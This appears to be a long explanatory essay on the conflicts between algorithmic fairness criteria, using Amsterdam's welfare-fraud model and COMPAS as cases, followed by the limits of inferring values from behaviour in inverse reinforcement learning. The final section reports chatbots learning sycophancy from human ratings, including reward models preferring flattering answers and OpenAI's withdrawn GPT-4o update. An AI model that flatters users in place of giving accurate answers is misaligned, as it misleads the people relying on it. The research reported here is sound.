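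The city decided to equalize the last row of the table because it considered wrongful investigations the main harm and thought every group should bear them equally. Its data scientists reweighted the training data. Among applicants whom officials had judged worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other applicants. This brought the two groups' recorded base rates closer together in the weighted data. On the earlier test data, Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

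Equalizing that share made two other disparities worse. The gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and the false positive rate for full-time parents, already higher than for other applicants, rose further above theirs. Lighthouse Reports calls the first trade-off mathematically guaranteed because, it says, reducing a gap in false positive rates must always widen a gap in precision or in the share flagged. This reads the theorem too broadly. Some disparity has to remain, but it may be possible to reduce several at once if the model is poorly tuned.

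Amsterdam's chosen measure, the share of the whole group wrongly flagged, is also easier to reconcile with the other measures than the false positive rate is. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants contain 30 and 20 faulty applications, and the model flags 20 people in each group, 12 of them correctly. The share flagged, the precision and the share of the whole group wrongly flagged are then equal across the groups. The groups differ mostly in missed cases, because the model misses 18 of 30 faulty applications in the first and 8 of 20 in the second. Amsterdam's base rates alone did not force the city to give up equal precision.

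In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

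None of the fairness theorems predicts such a reversal. They apply to any one set of applicants, and have no bearing on whether a correction made for one set will work for the next. The model flagged too many applications because the city had trained it on data in which faulty applications were common, which made the cutoff too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the cutoff would have solved this problem. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, the reweighting may have overcorrected, and with so few cases some of the swing may have been chance.

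The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023, though project staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Bias remained after the pilot ended because the work went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### What the audits leave open

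Both audits show that the criteria conflicted, and in Broward County some conflict was mathematically unavoidable with a score of that accuracy. But neither audit can rule out other contributing causes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) describe how a dishonest designer could hide discrimination behind a calibrated score. Suppose 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains everyone whose risk score is above 30%. The designer uses individual information to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores it for white defendants and gives them all 20%. Each score matches the reoffending rate of the defendants who receive it, yet the court detains no white defendants.

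The researchers had no evidence that anyone had done this, but ruling it out requires access to the model, and Northpointe refused to disclose the details of COMPAS. Amsterdam was far more open. It released its code, and because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, it agreed to run the journalists' tests itself and return the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as apparently the first of its kind. The journalists still had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

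### Courts and regulators

American courts have mostly dealt with the conflict without choosing a criterion. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy and upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The court required a written warning about the score's limitations, including the doubts about racial disparities, and told judges not to let the score determine whether or for how long someone goes to prison.

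The law also makes some statistical remedies risky. American discrimination law separates disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule has unequal effects. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) classes fairness criteria based on precision and those based on error rates as measures of disparate impact. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the safest way to equalize false positive rates is generally to set a different cutoff for each race. A government that did so would reduce unequal impact by treating people differently according to race, which American courts are very reluctant to allow.

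European law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and can allow unequal effects that have an objective justification. That leaves an agency to explain its choice of criterion, as Amsterdam did. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be registered but does not prescribe a fairness statistic. New York City came closer to prescribing one. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a bias audit before using automated tools to screen candidates. The audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people of each sex and race, which is the measure behind statistical parity, but the city sets no pass mark. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

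Critics of these systems want limits on their use instead of a better statistic. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that examines government systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions, and Amnesty International opposes any use of AI for such decisions. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients and advocates had already called on the city to abandon the experiment.

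Public registers can make such systems easier to scrutinize if someone keeps them accurate. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, lists the model as out of use. The version dated September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot ended, still described the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

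## How much approximate fairness criteria relax the conflict

The theorem rules out exactly equal error rates and precision, but courts and banks rarely need exact equality. If COMPAS had wrongly flagged 24% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones, ProPublica would have had little disparity to report. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue on this basis that the theorem matters much less in practice than most researchers assume.

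### What a small tolerance allows

Bell and colleagues began with accuracy, the share of all people whom an algorithm classifies correctly. If two groups have the same error rates, their accuracy differs by

(p₁ − p₂) × (FPR − FNR),

where p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. With base rates of 50% and 40%, a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 20%, the difference is only 2 points. Now suppose a designer lets accuracy and both error rates differ by up to 5 points. With a 10-point gap in base rates, every combination of error rates becomes possible. With a 20-point gap, three quarters of them do.

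ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about precision, though, which is harder to equalize. Bell and colleagues had no simple formula for it, so they counted the possible combinations in steps of one percentage point. With a 5-point tolerance, many combinations remained when the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%. More remained near 50% because Chouldechova's identity depends on the odds of the outcome, and the same gap in base rates changes the odds by a smaller factor there. Moving from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, compared with 2.25 for moving from 10% to 20%.

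Meeting the criteria within a tolerance can still harm one group. If both error rates are 40% in each of the invented groups, which have base rates of 50% and 40%, precision is 60% in the first group and 50% in the second. If the designer makes the algorithm worse for the first group, so that both error rates there rise to 45%, precision there falls to 55%. Each of the three quantities now differs by only 5 points between the groups, but the first group suffers more mistakes. Improving the algorithm for the second group would be better, if the data allowed it.

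Bell and colleagues looked for suitable combinations in five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and American census records. These gave 32 pairs of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, such as loan default and sex. For each pair, an optimization program searched for a set of people to flag that kept precision and both error rates in each group between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The researchers repeated the search for different shares of people flagged. The program succeeded at every share for 15 pairs, at some shares for 14, and at none for 3.

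Many of these cases were easy, since the base rates were less than 5 points apart in 12 of the 15 pairs where every share worked. Of the eight pairs with a gap of at least 10 points, only one worked at every share. (The gap in Broward County was 12 points.) It also mattered how close the base rates were to 50%. For a German exam, with base rates of 27% for rural and 9% for urban students, no share worked. For long commutes, the largest gap between racial groups was wider, at 21 points, but the rates ranged from 49% to 69%, and the program succeeded as long as it flagged no more than 55% of people.

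Flagging fewer people generally made the criteria easier to meet. Bell and colleagues attribute this to precision, which rises when a well-calibrated model flags only its highest-scoring cases. Their tolerance, which limits the ratio between the groups' rates, also becomes more lenient when an algorithm flags few people. They used ratios because a 5-point tolerance would accept false positive rates of 0.2% and 4%, a 20-fold difference. But when both rates are high, large differences between groups can pass a ratio test. If an algorithm catches 10% of people with the outcome in one group and 20% in the other, the false negative rates are 90% and 80%, which are close enough to pass even though people with the outcome are twice as likely to be caught in the second group.

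The program was also given everyone's outcome in advance, with precision capped at 70% to imitate an imperfect model. The experiments therefore show that the criteria can arithmetically be met together within the tolerance, but a model trained on the available features may not be able to meet them. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model. They also cite Rodolfa and colleagues, who trained real models for four public-policy problems and made false negative rates fairer without losing precision overall. That result is encouraging, but it equalizes only one of the three quantities.

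The Broward County figures can pass the same test. Suppose a court ignored 38% of the flags on Black defendants, chosen at random. Precision would stay at 63%, the false positive rate would fall from 45% to 28%, and all three quantities would be within 20% of the white figures. But the court would miss 55% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Making the false positive rates exactly equal would raise that share to 62%, so the tolerance prevents only a small part of the increase here. Raising the cutoff for Black defendants would do better than ignoring flags at random, but it would still treat people differently by race.

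Elzayn and Goldin tested standard fairness software on the COMPAS data and found that methods that reduced one disparity tended to increase another. The methods also made the predictions less accurate, which increased the total departure from the fairness conditions. This link with accuracy helps explain why Bell and colleagues found more workable combinations at higher precision.

### A calibrated score with equal error rates

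Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, need no tolerance because they calibrate the score but equalize error rates only in the decisions based on it.

Suppose again that both error rates are 40% in each of the invented groups. Among flagged people, 60% reoffend in the first group and 50% in the second. Among unflagged people, 40% and 31% do. If each person's score is the reoffending rate among the flagged or unflagged members of their own group, the scores are calibrated. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 45% will detain exactly the people the algorithm flagged, so the error rates are equal too. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds because it concerns average scores, and non-reoffenders average 48% in the first group but 38% in the second.

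The construction fails if the judge's cutoff is 55%, because flagged people in the second group reoffend at a lower rate than that. In general, precision has to be at least as high as the cutoff in both groups, and the reoffending rate among unflagged people has to be below it. More informative data make these conditions easier to meet.

Reich and Vijaykumar start with the most accurate score available. They find the error rates that both groups can reach and choose the ones with the lowest loss. They then randomly move some people to different scores, changing the scores as little as possible. On 6,150 COMPAS scores from Broward County, with a cutoff equivalent to a 46% risk of rearrest, the method eliminated the difference in error rates and kept the score calibrated.

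It did so by giving up equal precision. With Broward County's base rates and error rates about as good as those of COMPAS, precision would be 11 or 12 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, compared with 4 points in ProPublica's figures. Because scores are reassigned at random, two defendants with identical records can also receive different scores, and the new scores carry less information than the old ones. The guarantee covers only the chosen cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend it to a range of cutoffs, but this reduces accuracy further.

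They measured the cost to a decision-maker in a simulated lending problem. Using an American household survey, they predicted whether people would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and compared people with and without education beyond secondary school. Here they equalized only the share of creditworthy people who would get a loan:

| | More educated, approved | Less educated, approved | Lender's loss |
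|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score, equal approval | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

The approval figures cover only creditworthy applicants. Equal approval raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and keeping the score calibrated did not raise it further. Leaving out the sensitive features, a common approach to fairness, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

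As in this example, equality can come partly from making results worse for the group that was doing better. Matsui Smola and Smola looked for the most informative decisions with exactly equal error rates in three datasets, including COMPAS. On each of ten random splits of each dataset, requiring equal error rates reduced accuracy only for the group that was easier to predict.

### When people respond to the rule

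Base rates may themselves depend on how an institution makes decisions. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model settings such as tax compliance, where people choose how to behave knowing how an agency will judge them. Compliance costs each person some amount c. A favourable decision, such as not facing an audit, is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. If a share T of compliant people and a share F of non-compliant people get the favourable decision, a person complies when

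c ≤ r × (T − F).

The base rate of compliance in a group is the share of its members whose costs are low enough for them to comply. Suppose costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but average 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If T − F is 0.5 and the stakes are 2, everyone with a cost of up to 1 complies, which is 84% of the first group and 50% of the second. Raising the stakes to 4 for the second group raises its cutoff to 2, so 84% of its members comply as well. The base rates are now equal, so the theorem no longer prevents the groups from having both equal error rates and equal precision.

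Penn and Patty prove that some choice of decision rule and stakes always achieves this in their model without discouraging compliance. An agency first equalizes T and F across groups by making some decisions at random, then adjusts the stakes until the base rates match. If compliance costs are higher in one group across the whole distribution, the stakes have to differ between groups. Otherwise the same stakes can work for both, though sometimes only by rewarding people for *not* complying.

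This solution gives up equal consequences for the same decision. An audit or a fine might have to cost members of one group twice as much as members of another, and the agency would need to know how each group responds to incentives. Penn and Patty note that fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision, but they offer their construction as a proof of possibility rather than a recommendation. The model also assumes that people act before the algorithm judges them. Courts in Broward County use COMPAS to score defendants before the conduct it is meant to predict, so the result does not apply directly to it.

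Changing the training data can make a system look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data to equalize base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures. When the researchers used data from an audit study, which compares how employers treat similar applicants from different groups, a disparity of about 10% remained.

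### Whether fairness requires equal false positive rates

The conflict would disappear if one of the criteria had nothing to do with fairness. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that this is true of equal false positive rates. For example, the organizers of a caving trip might have to exclude anyone over six feet tall but be able to measure only people's strides. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. If the organizers exclude everyone with a long stride, they might wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who are short enough and 20 of the 100 women who are, which gives false positive rates of 50% and 20%. To equalize these rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride, who are just as likely to be too tall.

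Long argues that a fair procedure uses a cutoff that gives proper weight to each person's interest in avoiding a wrong decision. Equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Long imagines a court that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. Equal false positive rates would then require a much higher cutoff for Black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money.

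Brian Hedden makes a similar argument with coins. People in two rooms each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor flags everyone whose coin has a better than 50% chance of heads. In the first room, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, but the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, even though the predictor uses all the available information and applies the same rule to everyone.

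Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, accept that such examples refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but argue that it does not always require calibration either. On their definition, discrimination involves treating members of a social group worse because they belong to it, typically in a way that leaves the group worse off. An uncalibrated recommendation system can do this, but in another of their examples, a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores, the error rates are equal, and neither group is worse off. They also point out that Deborah Hellman's defense of error rates is compatible with Long's and Hedden's examples. On their reading, Hellman holds that unequal error rates matter when they imply that wrongful punishment counts for less, relative to wrongful leniency, in one group than in the other.

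Long's argument is convincing when the risk estimates are accurate and use the relevant information. It is weaker if arrest records exaggerate one group's risk, which Long acknowledges is a problem. It is also weaker if a court has collected worse information about one group. That group's defendants might then resemble the people in the second room, whose coins are harder to predict, and unequal error rates would be a good reason to look for the cause. Dropping the criterion does not help the people whom COMPAS wrongly flagged. But if Long is right, the difference between the groups' false positive rates is not unfair in itself, and nobody has to give up fairness because of the theorem.

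### Where the conflict stays large

The theorem applies to yes-or-no outcomes, and Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can vanish for outcomes that vary by degree. Suppose borrowers' repayments are spread evenly from 0% to 100% of a loan, and a lender can tell only whether someone will repay more than half. The lender predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for the others. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half both groups have the same distribution of repayments. The predictions are calibrated for both groups, and people who repay the same amount get the same score. This example is highly stylized, and the conflict returns if one group's share of borrowers rises steadily with the amount repaid and the average prediction never changes faster than that amount.

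For yes-or-no outcomes, the size of the conflict depends on which criteria a designer wants. Equal error rates and statistical parity are easiest to combine when prediction is weak. If two groups have equal error rates, the shares of each group flagged differ by the gap in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. At about the accuracy of COMPAS, the shares differ by only 3 percentage points in Broward County.

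For calibration and balanced scores, weak prediction makes the conflict worse. Suppose a score is calibrated within each group. Let d be the average gap between the two groups' scores among people with the same outcome, weighted by how common each outcome is in the first group. The averaging argument from the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues gives

d = (p₁ − p₂) × (1 − s),

where s is how much higher reoffenders score than non-reoffenders, on average, in the second group. If each Broward County defendant's score were the rearrest rate of flagged or unflagged people of the same race, s would be about 9 percentage points among white defendants. Black defendants would then score about 11 points higher than white defendants with the same outcome. To reduce that gap to 5 points without changing the base rates, s would have to be about 58 points.

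## Why behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's values

The fairness theorems leave people to decide which criterion matters to them. Some AI researchers hope that machines can learn what people care about by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot determine this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

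Suppose a woman always picks tea over coffee. She may love tea and choose what she likes. She may hate tea but always pick whatever she likes least. Or she may not care about either drink and choose tea out of habit. Nobody could tell from her orders alone which case is true, but a host who wanted to please her should serve tea in the first case and coffee in the second.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

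A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action and stands for what the agent values. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. If planner p turns reward function R into policy π, then p(R) = π. The tea drinker's policy has at least three such explanations:

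| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Perverse tea hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards |

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize a specified reward. Copying people's behaviour would be simpler than inferring their rewards, but a program that only copies people can't outperform them and may fail in unfamiliar surroundings. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps, where developers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

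### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. A person who orders tea purely out of habit has such a planner, because she would order tea even if she secretly craved coffee.

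The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More observations or computing power therefore wouldn't help, because the policy doesn't contain enough information to identify the reward function. Asking the woman what she likes doesn't help either, because her answer is one more action, and a planner can account for a false answer as easily as for an unwanted cup of tea.

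Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that a preference for simple explanations does not help to infer an agent's values from its behaviour. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The no-free-lunch theorem, by contrast, lost most of its practical force because real data turned out to be much simpler than its uniform average implies.

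A program that describes a planner and a reward function can produce the policy with one more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function. So no explanation of the policy can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The three kinds of explanation in the table are all close to this minimum, because each is the policy plus a few lines. For the creature of habit, those lines define a planner that ignores rewards and a reward function that is always zero.

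If we negate every reward in the true reward function and have the true planner reverse the signs again before it starts, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only two short instructions. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is more complicated than the trivial ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong answer. A full explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, which suggests that the true split between goals and biases contains information that the behaviour lacks. This conjecture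 might be false, because the shortest description of someone's behaviour could happen to include that person's actual goals and biases. Even then, the true explanation would only be as simple as the trivial ones and its own opposite, so a preference for simplicity would not single it out.

Complexity depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code, but they would need to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help identify the true explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex rules out the three trivial explanations, but it should still allow others that divide the complexity more evenly.

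### What a wrong split can cost

Regret is the reward that a machine loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Let M be the total reward that the best policy earns under some reward function R, m the total for the worst policy, and v the total for the machine's policy. If R is the person's true reward function, the machine's regret is M − v. If the true reward function is −R, the worst policy becomes the best, and the regret is v − m. These two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger one is at least (M − m)/2. If R is the reward function for which M − m is largest, the larger regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

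In the tea example, suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A machine that always serves tea loses nothing per cup if the woman wants tea and 2 if she doesn't. A machine that chooses by coin toss loses 1 per cup on average in either case, which is the best guarantee possible without information about the woman's planner.

This is a worst case, and the theorem does not establish how likely it is. The theorem also applies only to machines built without any assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes. Working systems include such an assumption, usually that people choose what they want, apart from random mistakes. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how far that assumption narrows down the values a person might have, and on what happens when it is wrong.

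### What stays unknown about a rational agent

Even if an observer knows that an agent is fully rational, several reward functions can fit its behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the formula for this milder ambiguity, known as potential shaping:

new reward(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Here r(s, a) is the original reward for taking action a in situation s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The discount factor β, a number below 1, measures how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The function h can assign any number to each situation.

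Suppose β is 0.9, and h is 10 inside a certain café and 0 everywhere else. Entering now gives the agent a bonus of 9. Leaving on the next step gives a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes a step later, so the two cancel. Staying an extra step adds a penalty of 1 but discounts the exit penalty further, and the total is again zero. In general, shaping changes the total reward of every plan by −h(starting situation). This amount is the same for all plans from the same starting point, so the best plan remains the best.

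The difference matters when the environment changes. If the café locks its door, an agent with the new reward function still earns 9 each time it tries the door, and it never loses reward for leaving because it never gets in. It could therefore keep trying the door forever. A person with the original reward function would walk past, which would show an observer that the person's reward function doesn't include the bonus.

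More varied data can therefore reduce this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine a rational agent's reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn equally transferable rewards.

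Their main guarantee assumes an expert who acts optimally, with a known amount of randomness. If the expert falls short of this, the bound gains an error term proportional to the shortfall. New environments don't reduce Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because the habit explanation can fit the behaviour in any number of them.

### Predictions that economists can make anyway

Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that their standard model is equivalent to one that machine-learning researchers use. In the economists' version, people always choose the best option, but they have private reasons that an observer can't see. In the other version, people value some randomness in their own choices. Both lead to the same formula:

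probability of action a = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)),

where Q(a) is the value of an action, including its effect on the future, and the sum covers all available actions. If the tea drinker instead picked tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%, the value of tea would exceed that of coffee by about 1, the natural logarithm of 73/27. Her choices reveal only this difference, not the two values. They also can't show which of the two versions is true of her.

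With 100 situations and five actions in each, a policy contains 400 independent probabilities, but the reward function contains 500 numbers, so behaviour leaves one number per situation undetermined. Economists often supply it by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each situation, such as doing nothing. In a study of online serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that a reader who stops reading gets zero reward from then on. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for new circumstances may be wrong.

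Some questions can be answered without the numbers that behaviour leaves undetermined. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, within this model, all reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, because shaping changes the value of both by the same amount. The result holds only if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite other work identifying some predictions about changed environments that behaviour also determines.

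Such predictions can matter for public policy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show directly what lowering it would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust summarize, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax. They calculated that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

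All these results assume that the agent is rational, and a good fit to its behaviour does not confirm that assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the standard model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If the tea drinker in fact always picks what she likes less, an economist who assumes she is rational will get every comparison backwards.

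Even a rational agent with a known goal can be hard to predict if its beliefs are unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far, but they would lead it to choose different treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage over the first could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer can still use past behaviour to rule out some decisions, especially when the new condition was already common in the old data.

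### Experiments with wrong models of people

Real people are not rational in the way these models assume. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A program that instead attributed the delay to a bias toward immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

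Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half of them also acted with random noise. A neural network played the part of the planner. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the highest possible true reward this earned, averaged over all the demonstrators:

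| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed good choices with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row closely matches what we would expect from the theorem. Without an initial assumption of rationality, the program found an explanation that fitted the demonstrators' behaviour but was wrong. It recovered almost nothing of what they wanted, yet it was better at predicting what they would do. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner.

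A weak assumption was enough to avoid this failure, since the successful version only started from rationality and could then move away from it. Replacing the flexible network with an exact planning method raised the score for an optimal demonstrator from about 87% to 98%, but the exact method scored only 9% for a demonstrator who was rational apart from random noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, learning methods would need to build in some knowledge of human biases.

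Irrationality can even make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes is larger, so an observer can't tell which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, but the observer needs a correct model of the optimist to learn from this. The paper reports that a wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

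Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first proved that a nearly accurate model of human behaviour can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum. The proof constructs this person by changing the behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

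Their second theorem covers people whose behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must never lead them to switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c measures how sharply the behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

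The researchers tested how the accuracy of their model of a person affects the accuracy of the inferred reward. They used simulated people and ten real ones, who played a spacecraft-landing game. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the model came closer to the way these people played, the inferred reward steadily improved, and no small error in the model caused a large failure. That is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the first theorem, but the tests were easier because the unknown reward was always a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The theorems also assume that a correct model of the person would give a unique answer, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

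However, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in theoretical work that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. This is compatible with the guarantee from Hong and colleagues because that guarantee holds only under their smoothness condition. Neither result shows how often real behaviour meets that condition in tasks more complicated than landing a simulated spacecraft.

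### Adding what the behaviour lacks

People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set that machines could use.

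*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. If the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations, the person may not care about that distance, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend only on the product of how much the person cares about a feature and how much attention they pay to it. If that product is close to zero, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone which of the two is small, but it can sometimes find out by asking.

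The robot looks for features that vary unusually widely, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests led to more accurate rewards than random requests. The method doesn't refute the theorem, because it relies on two plausible assumptions that don't come from the demonstrations. It assumes that people attend to a feature once the robot mentions it, and that a language model can suggest which features people are likely to care about.

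The same action can fit opposite desires, even when the agent is rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a game of poker. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, so that he will like her, and believe from his confident play that he has the better hand. Someone who could look inside her head might see whether she was using the cards or Bob's manner, but they would first need to know which parts of her brain represent each. Artificial networks are easier to inspect than brains, though the evidence can still fit more than one explanation of how a network works.

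### Flattery learned from ratings

Companies that build chatbots usually train them partly on human ratings. They fit a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. They often fit the reward model with the economists' formula. If raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 60% of the time, the reward model scores the flattering answer about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40.

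The flattering answer's 0.41 lead over the accurate one combines what raters value with how flattery affects their judgment. Raters may truly value the flattering answer 0.41 more, or they may value the accurate answer 1 more while flattery shifts their ratings 1.41 the other way. A million more ratings of the same kind would make the 0.41 estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

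Chatbots have learned to flatter. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that reward models trained on their preferences do the same. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

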